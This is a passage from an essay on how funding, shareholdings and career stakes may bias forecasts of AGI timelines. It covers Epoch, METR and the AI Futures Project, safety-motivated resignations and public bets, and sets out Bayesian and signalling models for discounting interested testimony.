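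In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test in December. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different model on a different set of problems, probably with more computing power. But forecasters who extrapolated from the 25% were relying on a result obtained under conditions that OpenAI chose. They would still have been right to expect rapid progress, since AI was solving open problems in mathematics less than two years later.

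Epoch now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It also looks for projects that it can publish with full editorial control, though it makes exceptions for some confidential work. When OpenAI paid for a harder set of 48 FrontierMath problems, Epoch withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. OpenAI remains a customer, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch has also worked for Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms.

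Epoch also holds shares in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It explains that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it means Epoch gains financially if investors become more optimistic about AI. Epoch discloses the shareholdings on the same page as its funders, though disclosure did little to protect the listeners in Cain's experiments.

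METR has said that it does not accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits. It therefore still depends on the companies' cooperation, because a laboratory may deny further access to an evaluator who offends it. Other safety researchers do take the companies' money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a research fund of more than $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Tallinn and other philanthropists.

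### Whether the AI Futures Project's dates followed its funding

Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his OpenAI shares at risk when he left the company in 2024, runs the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. The project depends on donations, so if its funding drives its forecasts, we would expect it to be reluctant to move its predicted dates later.

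Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have published enough dated forecasts to test this. The table gives the date by which each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

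| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During 2025 Kokotajlo postponed his predicted date by about three years, and Lifland postponed his by a similar amount after April. The reasons Lifland gave in July included corrections to the project's own model and an experiment in which METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools. METR is also funded by donations, and its result made AI look less impressive.

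Donors kept supporting the project through these changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommended $505,000 for it, and the 2025 recommendation was four times as large. By September 2025 the AI Futures Project had received $1.44 million of the new SFF money and $3.05 million from private donors. It lists SFF and "a major individual donor" as its main sources of funding but does not identify the donor, so readers cannot assess that donor's interests.

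The donations do not prove that later dates are good for fundraising, because *AI 2027* had attracted about a million visitors in the meantime, and its title may have helped attract them. When the project published it, 2027 was the single year its authors considered most likely, but both Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance of AGI by then below 50%. The project admits that it did not report their later median dates very prominently. If the project's stake distorted anything in 2025, it was most likely the choice of year for the title. But the title may simply reflect Kokotajlo's own date, which was 2027 when the team began writing.

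The team has also published its errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change in April mainly to faster progress in programming. In August the forecasts moved only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the latest update, in November, all the forecasters concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

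Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was METR's estimate, which Aschenbrenner also cited, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent speed-up. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their previous model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions.

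A surprise of that size is a good reason to change a forecast, so fundraising isn't needed to explain the earlier dates. But METR's estimate of 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and at 1.1, AI's contribution would be only about 8%. METR also removed from the public report the evidence for one of its main conclusions, that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, so Taylor's complaint about secret reasons applies again. METR did publish its estimate, its range of uncertainty and the fact that the 80% was a guess, which is close to what the commenters recommended in 2019.

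Lifland's earlier forecasts show the danger of discounting other people's forecasts too heavily for bias. In 2021 he gave 2060 as his date for AGI, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates or had joined the field because they already expected AGI early. A year later he moved the date to 2050, writing that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests. In 2024 he moved it to 2035, and he thinks one reason was spending a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner, so colleagues can evidently influence a forecast even when no grant is involved.

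### An incentive to predict early dates without any grant

Forecasters may also favour early dates because they want recognition soon. Someone who predicts that AGI will not arrive before 2050 has to wait until then to be proved right, much longer than someone who predicts it for 2027. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this impatience can distort forecasts even under a scoring rule that would normally reward honesty.

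Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening by a deadline, including a 20% chance that it happens early. As soon as the outcome is known, the forecaster loses points based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecaster cares 50% more about an early score than a late one, the 20% chance of an early event gets a weight of 30. Adding the 30% chance of a later event gives a total weight of 60 for the event happening, compared with 50 for it not happening. The forecaster therefore does best by stating 60/110, or about 55%, despite believing 50%.

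Hoga and Lehmann tested the idea on 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. They compared 775 questions whose answers would become known on a fixed date, such as who would win an election, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Metaculus awards reputation points as soon as a question has an answer, so only the second group offered an early reward for predicting that the event would happen.

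The main analysis covers 202 people who had made many forecasts about events with a fixed date and many about events that could happen early. It compares each person's two sets of forecasts, weighted so that the sets cover similar topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 33% with a fixed date and 36% if the event could happen early. For events that happened 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%. The difference in how forecasts related to outcomes was highly significant, and removing the extra error would have improved accuracy by more than 3.5%.

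A general tendency to expect dramatic events might produce the same pattern. To test for this, Hoga and Lehmann examined a few questions asking whether something would *not* happen. Forecasts on these were too low, as their theory predicts, whereas a tendency to say yes to everything would have made them too high. However, a belief that change comes quickly could also explain the result, because it would lower the probability forecasters gave to nothing happening.

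The result applies only loosely to AGI. About 2% of the fixed-date forecasts and 3% of the others concerned AI, and half of all forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect to grow with longer waits, but most of the long-range questions on Metaculus have no answer yet. The bias, if it exists, would also affect people in every camp, including academics with no grant for AI safety and anonymous users who forecast as a hobby.

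Forecasts of AI can still be too late overall if other errors are larger. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, so the finding suits his interests. He says he also underestimated AI.

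Hoga and Lehmann's preferred remedy is to ask about a fixed date and delay the reward until then. A forecaster would estimate the chance that AGI exists on 1 January 2030, and nobody would receive a score before that day, even if AGI arrived in 2027.

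## Forecasters who gave something up

Before Daniel Kokotajlo ran a forecasting group funded by donations, he risked about $2 million of OpenAI shares so that he could criticise the company. Other people in AI have also accepted losses for something they said they believed. Such a loss can be evidence of sincerity, depending on its size and what the person got in return.

### When a sacrifice is convincing

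The economist Michael Spence explained the reasoning in "Job Market Signaling" (1973), using the example of employers who pay graduates more even if university taught them nothing useful. He argued that studying takes more effort for less able people, so if a degree is hard enough, only able people will find it worth getting. More generally, an act separates two groups when one gains from it on balance and the other loses.

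Suppose a researcher must give up shares to resign in protest, and the resulting fame is worth $1 million to anyone who resigns. A researcher who sincerely thinks the company is dangerous would also pay $1.5 million to stop working on its models, while one who is only pretending to think so would pay nothing.

| Shares given up | Pretender's net gain | Believer's net gain | Who resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
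| $0.5 million | +$0.5 million | +$2 million | Both |
| $2 million | −$1 million | +$0.5 million | Only the believer |
| $4 million | −$3 million | −$1.5 million | Neither |

In this example, a resignation is good evidence of belief only if the shares are worth between $1 million and $2.5 million. Researchers who are only pretending to believe would also resign if the shares were worth less, and even those who do believe would stay if they were worth more. The shares' value here means the loss the researcher expected at the time, regardless of what happened later.

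American federal courts apply similar reasoning to statements. They generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. If the speaker is unavailable to testify, they make an exception for a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the damaging parts of a statement. A man caught with cocaine had admitted knowing about the drugs, which hurt him, but said they belonged to someone else, which might have helped him.

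### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares in OpenAI

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would develop AGI responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and he refused, although he stood to lose his vested shares (those he had already earned) by doing so. TIME valued the shares at about $2 million, and he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

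He kept his vested shares. In May 2024, after Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI was worth about $86 billion in early 2024 and $852 billion by March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). If he sold nothing, his $2 million stake would have grown to almost $20 million, before dilution from new shares.

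This lucky outcome does not make his refusal less convincing, because he could not count on it. He may have suspected that a court would stop OpenAI from taking the shares, but even a 50% chance of losing them would have meant an expected loss of $1 million.

The refusal later helped his reputation a good deal. *TIME* included him in its 2024 list of influential people in AI, and the AI Futures Project refers visitors to that profile on its staff page. 80,000 Hours mentioned the refusal when introducing an interview with him. But he seems not to have planned on fame. Shortly after leaving, he wrote that he was unsure what he wanted to say about OpenAI and was a bit scared of media attention.

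His refusal is strong evidence that he valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI more than the money, but much weaker evidence for any date for AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that month, says he turned down nearly $1 million in shares for a similar reason. He then started a fund to profit from AGI. Both men expected AGI soon, but so did many colleagues who signed.

### Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

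Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He added on Twitter that Google had acted very responsibly.

Hinton lost much less than Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose. He was 75 and had worked at Google for ten years, since it bought his small company for $44 million. He told *MIT Technology Review* that his age was another reason for leaving, because he was no longer as good at detailed technical work. Many people retire at that age with no public message, so his resignation alone is weak evidence of his beliefs.

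Hinton's statements about his own work are better evidence. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted it, and that he no longer thought smarter-than-human AI was 30 to 50 years away. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years. His reputation rests on neural networks, so he had a professional reason to defend them. The warning was not entirely against his interest, however, since calling neural networks dangerously powerful also implies that his life's work succeeded. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but for research he had done decades earlier.

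Hinton has also been sincerely wrong. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. He had nothing obvious to gain from the forecast, which discouraged students from entering a profession that went on to do well.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Mills (2026) explains in *Scoop* that employees have to stay for six before they receive any shares. His first shares would have vested in early November.

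Coxon has not said how many shares he would have received. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) gives a rough idea of what such jobs pay. If Anthropic had promised him shares at the same yearly rate, six months' worth would have been $750,000. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had mostly worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon could have received his by keeping quiet for two more months, which makes his sacrifice unusually easy to interpret.

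He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if customers or recruits left Anthropic, its main rival, but this is an unlikely motive because he criticised both companies. He also gained attention from his post, which drew more than 115 million views, but State of AI reports that he has left the industry, so he is not using that attention to get a better job in it.

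Coxon made two claims that need different kinds of evidence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked alongside those people, so his honesty matters a great deal here, and giving up his shares is evidence of it. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that, in the most aggressive scenarios, events could be out of control by the end of 2027. His sacrifice does not make him a better judge of that. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that competition would force it to.

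Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Hubinger wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought the risk from current models was low. No bank preparing a flotation would want a senior employee to say that weeks beforehand. But Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for candour, and the head of an alignment team has a professional interest in the problem being hard and important. Hubinger therefore gave up less by speaking publicly than someone at another company might have.

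### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose, and threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon announced that it would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

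A federal court in California has since found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, which rests on a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

The contract alone was a small sacrifice, worth less than 1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. The designation could have cost much more, because it also affects companies that work for the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, although a company that is suing has a reason to emphasise the damage. Amodei himself bore only a small part of any loss, because he owns 1.4% of the shares and so loses $14 million for every $1 billion the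 company's value falls.

Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and investors more than doubled the company's valuation by May. Nobody knows how much of that growth came from the dispute. When Amodei refused, he knew what the Pentagon was threatening but could not have been sure of the growth, so the refusal is good evidence that the company cared about the two restrictions.

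Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence about whether the company believes AI could cause extinction. Amodei's stated reasons were that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. The second reason went against his own interest, since he was telling a large customer that his product was not good enough for the job.

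### Executives who admit a weakness

Elon Musk similarly admitted on 10 November 2026 that his company's unreleased model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, International Business Times UK reported. He also predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, that is, by early February 2027.

A court applying *Williamson* would separate these two claims. The admission hurt Musk's business, while the prediction encouraged customers and investors to wait for the next model. Even the admission did him little harm, because independent testers would soon have compared the two models anyway. Sam Altman also paired an admission with a prediction in a November 2025 memo to OpenAI's staff, which The Information obtained. He warned that Google's progress could cause "temporary economic headwinds" and said OpenAI would catch up. He was writing for employees,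 so he was probably not trying to influence investors, but he may have wanted his staff to work harder.

Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who called the company's shares overvalued while owning about $700,000 of them. A contract still prevented Ho from selling, so Ho would have lost money if the price fell. But Ho had founded a new company the day before, and it was already attracting heavy interest. Investors who take money out of the large laboratories might put it into start-ups like Ho's.

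### Public bets on AI

A bet makes a forecaster pay for being wrong and requires both sides to agree in advance on what would count as wrong. Gary Marcus has offered several. According to The Next Web (2022), he first challenged Elon Musk to bet $100,000 on AGI by 2029, to be settled by five tasks that included reading a novel and answering questions about it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. After Musk's April 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any human, Marcus offered him another bet in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

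| Bet | Stakes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's offer to Musk: no AGI by 2029 | $500,000 | Musk did not accept |
| Marcus's offer to Musk: no AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | $1 million, then $10 million | Musk did not accept, and would have lost |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage: AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $2,000 from Marcus or $20,000 from Brundage | Not due |
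| Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Reputation only | Came true in July 2025 |
| Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky: AI ends the world before 2030 | $100 paid in 2017 against $200 in 2030 | Not due |

Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast. He was worth roughly $200 billion in 2024, so $10 million meant as much to him as $5 does to someone with $100,000. Accepting would mainly have given a critic publicity. Marcus wrote that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place, because the claim was so strong that it was almost certain to fail.

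Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus and gave him ten-to-one odds. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges would decide the winner, and the loser would give to a charity of the winner's choice. At those odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, while Marcus needs a chance of only 9%. The bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's, although Brundage may not see giving $20,000 to charity as a complete loss.

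The choice of tasks in a bet matters as much as the odds. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. But forecasters on the same site expected him to be wrong about an easier list with a later deadline, putting the chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed feats before 2030 at 96%.

Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), two contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, bet on whether the market would crash. One sign of a crash would be Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25% and Marcus put Remmelt's chance at 4%, so any odds between 3 to 1 and 24 to 1 would have looked profitable to both of them. Nvidia's latest quarterly figure was more than twelve times the threshold.

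Christiano and Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry about AI risk, risked only their reputations as forecasters. In 2022, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Yudkowsky deserves credit for giving the event at least twice the probability Christiano did, but he hadn't said it was likely either.

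### Why bets on catastrophe rarely work

A person who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win, so Caplan, an economist, paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance at the start of 2017. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

But this is also a loan. Doubling over 13 years works out at about 5.5% a year above inflation, a rate that many borrowers with no fear of AI would accept. Suppose someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within nine years borrows $100 that they must repay only if people survive. Ignoring ordinary interest, they should be willing to repay up to $125, because there is an 80% chance they will have to. That adds only 2.5% a year, so even a 20% chance of extinction changes the terms of the loan very little. The lender also has to trust the borrower to have the money years later, and someone who expects the world to end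 has less reason to set money aside for repayment.

Forecasters can more easily bet on events that should come before a catastrophe, such as AI taking over most AI research. Such a bet tests their timeline, but people who agree on the timeline may still disagree about whether the result will be dangerous.

### People who stay, and people who leave quietly

The public hears from only some of the people who know these companies well. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained that August. Most of those who left did not make headlines. Before Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement for departing employees, those who signed it could not criticise the company or even mention the agreement, so outsiders could easily have mistaken their silence for approval.

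Others stay because leaving would cost too much. An employee who receives OpenAI's average stock pay may hold several million dollars in shares after a few years. That would put them in the last row of the table on resignations, where even a believer does not resign. Anonymity makes it less risky to speak. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others signed a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public without retaliation, and all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. An anonymous warning is weaker evidence of sincerity because the speaker risks less, but it can come from people who would otherwise say nothing.

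Employees who think the danger is small have no comparable way to prove that they mean it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of whom are alarmed, and four of those resign in public. The public then hears only from alarmed researchers. The 80 who are not alarmed may be equally sincere, but nobody reports on researchers who stay in their jobs.

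## How much to discount a forecast when the stake is known

Few forecasters give up enough to prove they are sincere, so listeners usually have to judge people who still have a stake. Many respond by pointing to the forecaster's motive. Jensen Huang did this when he said people who warn about AI must have ulterior motives, and critics do it when they answer a laboratory leader's forecast by mentioning the leader's shares. Philosophers disagree about when this response is fair.

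### Arguments and testimony

Logic textbooks usually treat discounting an argument because of the arguer's interests as a fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the textbook version as blaming an opponent's position on self-interest or dogmatic bias. Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* explains that a person with a conflict of interest may make bad decisions, but when that person offers an argument, the listener decides whether to accept it, so the arguer's interests are a distraction. For example, Michael Burry's options don't affect how long AI chips stay useful.

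The other side points out that people often have to take a speaker's word. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton thinks personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when someone's character bears on the point at issue. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how non-specialists should choose between experts who disagree. He imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still be right, but the driver no longer has a reason to believe them. Goldman treats interests similarly. If a listener has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the listener should trust the other expert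 more.

Most forecasts combine argument, which readers can assess for themselves, with testimony, which they have to take on trust. The forecaster's stake matters mainly for the testimony. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, anyone can check the growth in computing power and judge whether comparing AI models with schoolchildren makes sense, so his stake matters little for either. But when Anthropic told investors that AI might soon accelerate its research dramatically, it relied on internal estimates that outsiders can't check. The stake matters most for a bare statement that AGI is two years away, because such a statement is entirely testimony.

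An argument can also mislead by omitting evidence, even if every premise is true. A forecaster's stake is a good reason to look for missing evidence, but not to reject the evidence presented. Listeners who cannot follow a technical dispute can still notice when only one of the experts answers the other's objections. Goldman considers this a modest sign of expertise, but warns that a quick, polished delivery may only reflect practice in debating.

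### Updating on a single statement

A reader can weigh any piece of testimony with a likelihood ratio, as with the extinction warning in Anthropic's prospectus:

odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will do most office work by 2030, and the founder of an AI company then predicts that it will. The founder would make this prediction 95% of the time if it were true and, because it helps sell shares, 80% of the time if it were false. In 100 such situations, the founder would make the prediction in 38 of the 40 where it is true and in 48 of the 60 where it is false. The prediction is therefore true in 38 of the 86 cases where the founder makes it, so the reader's estimate should rise only to about 44%.

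Suppose the founder says that the company's own models have stopped improving, which the reader also thought 40% likely. A founder might admit this 30% of the time if it were true, and only 5% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 such cases, that gives 12 true admissions and 3 false ones, so the reader's estimate should rise to 80%. The speaker is the same in both examples, but the admission is stronger evidence because a founder would so rarely make it if it were false.

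A stake can make a forecast worthless as evidence, but it does not normally make it evidence for the opposite. If the founder in the first example would predict success whatever the truth, the reader's estimate should stay at 40%. It should fall below 40% only if the founder is more likely to predict success when the prediction is false than when it is true. Readers who conclude that a forecast must be wrong because it helps to sell shares have discounted it too much.

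### Correcting a date

A date needs a slightly longer calculation. Let *m* be the reader's own estimate of the time until AGI and *s* its standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty. (With a bell-shaped distribution, there is about a two-thirds chance that the truth lies within one standard deviation of the estimate.) Let *r* be the forecaster's figure and *e* the standard deviation of the forecaster's honest error. The stake makes the forecast too early by *b* years on average, and *u* is the reader's uncertainty about *b*. The reader's new estimate is then

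*m* + *w* × (*r* + *b* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*² + *u*²).

Here *b* includes both deliberate exaggeration and motivated reasoning, since the reader needs to correct the date for either. In another invented example, the reader expects AGI in 8 years, with a standard deviation of 5 years. A laboratory leader predicts 2 years, with an honest error of 3 years.

| What the reader assumes about the bias | Forecast after correction | Weight on the forecast | New estimate | Standard deviation |
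|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2 years | 74% | 3.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 years too early, exactly | 5 years | 74% | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 years too early, give or take 2 | 5 years | 66% | 6.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 3 years too early, give or take 6 | 5 years | 36% | 6.9 years | 4.0 years |
| Direction unknown, give or take 6 | 2 years | 36% | 5.9 years | 4.0 years |

The discount adds back the expected bias, which changes the forecast from 2 years to 5, and gives the forecast less weight because the bias is uncertain. When the reader doesn't know which way the stake biases the forecast, as often happens with AI companies, there is no expected bias to add back, but the forecast still deserves less weight. If the uncertainty were unlimited, the reader would ignore the leader's forecast and return to the earlier estimate of 8 years.

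Readers who ignore every forecaster with a stake still depend on their own forecast, which may be worse. In 2020, for example, a reader who dismissed the laboratories' dates and relied on Metaculus would have expected AGI almost four decades later than the site's current forecast.

The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, so it gives a small probability to dates already past and none to AGI never arriving. A bigger problem is estimating *b*. Researchers have measured the bias of stock analysts and drug trials, but not in years on a timeline. Most readers of AI forecasts are therefore closer to the last two rows of the table than to the second, and should mainly give a forecast less weight rather than add a precise number of years to it.

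### How much an interested adviser can convey

The calculation treats the bias as fixed, but a forecaster who exaggerates on purpose can adapt to the listener's corrections. Crawford and Sobel showed that such a forecaster can credibly reveal only a range. Wolitzky (2024) gives equations for the widths of these ranges in *Lecture 4*, a class at MIT.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and a forecaster who knows the date wants listeners to believe it will come two years earlier than it will. If listeners believed any exact date, the forecaster would say eight years when the answer was ten, so exact dates cannot be credible. The forecaster can still credibly say either "within 14 years" or "after 14 years". Listeners who hear the first message will guess 7 years, the middle of the range, and those who hear the second will guess 17. If the true answer is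 exactly 14, the forecaster wants them to believe 12, which is equally far from both guesses. The first message serves the forecaster better if the true answer is earlier than 14 years, and the second if it is later, so the forecaster has no reason to lie about which range is correct.

The convenient message covers 14 years and the inconvenient one only six, so listeners learn more when the forecaster says something unwelcome. A larger bias leaves fewer possible messages. If *b* is the bias as a share of the whole scale, the forecaster can convey *N* different ranges only if

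2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

A forecaster with a bias of one year in 20 can convey three ranges, one with a bias of two years can convey two, and one with a bias of five years or more can convey nothing. Wolitzky notes that a "babbling" outcome, in which messages carry no information, is also always possible. If listeners ignore everything a forecaster says, the forecaster has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listeners are right to ignore the forecaster.

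These results apply to statements that speakers can falsify without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such statements at one end of a scale and information that speakers can withhold but not falsify at the other. A podcast interview is near the first end and a company's audited revenue is closer to the second, so the same executive's claims deserve different discounts in the two settings.

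Even a speaker who always wants the same response can give useful comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants to make a sale but does not care which one the buyer takes. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and this information raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. An AI executive who exaggerates the speed of progress may still be a good guide to which abilities will arrive first, unless the company makes more money from one of them.

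### Listening to several interested people

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, add a second adviser to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both advisers know the truth, and the second speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener learns no more from the pair than from the less biased adviser alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are so biased that neither reveals anything. The published version (2001) adds that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the whole truth.

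Huang and Sam Altman both gain when people expect demand for AI to grow, so their agreement on that subject is weak evidence. Agreement is more informative when it comes from people with opposing interests. Gary Marcus has built a reputation by pointing out the failures of language models, so his praise for the Riemann proof is stronger evidence of the proof's quality than Anthropic's would be.

The midpoint between two opposed forecasts can still be wrong, because one forecaster may be much more biased than the other. If AGI is ten years away, and one forecaster says 9 years while another says 19, the midpoint is 14, which is four years too late. The advisers in Krishna and Morgan's model also know the right answer, whereas nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A debate between an AI executive and a sceptic can therefore expose bad arguments but cannot reveal the date.

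Goldman shows why the number of people on one side can mislead too. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener who has heard the guru gets no further evidence from the followers. Goldman proves that this also holds for a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the follower is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. A second expert adds evidence only if that expert might have caught the first one's mistake. In November 2026, Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both moved their forecast dates earlier, partly because of the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

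A shared bias has a similar effect. Suppose ten laboratory leaders all say 2 years, and the reader thinks they share a bias of 3 years, give or take 6. Their honest errors partly cancel out but the bias does not, so the reader's estimate should be 6.9 years after hearing one leader and 6.8 after hearing all ten. A reader who mistakenly treated the ten forecasts as independent would estimate 5.5 years.

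### The British Treasury's correction for optimism

Governments face a similar problem when officials or contractors forecast the cost of a project they want to build. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that actual costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Railways also attracted about half as many passengers as planners had predicted. Flyvbjerg argues that if bad data or poor methods were to blame, forecasts would be too high as well as too low, and the errors would shrink as methods improved. But cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He blames a mixture of sincere optimism and deliberate understatement of costs to win funding.

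Forecasters can use Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, without knowing which of these was responsible. They find a group of similar past projects, work out how the results were distributed, and place the new project within that distribution. Flyvbjerg gives the example of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on and finished eight years later.

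The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. For departments without data of their own, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* supplies standard percentages, called uplifts, which come from the consultancy Mott MacDonald's study of past projects. Officials start with the following uplifts.

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to construction time |
|---|---|---|
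| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 39% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 25% |
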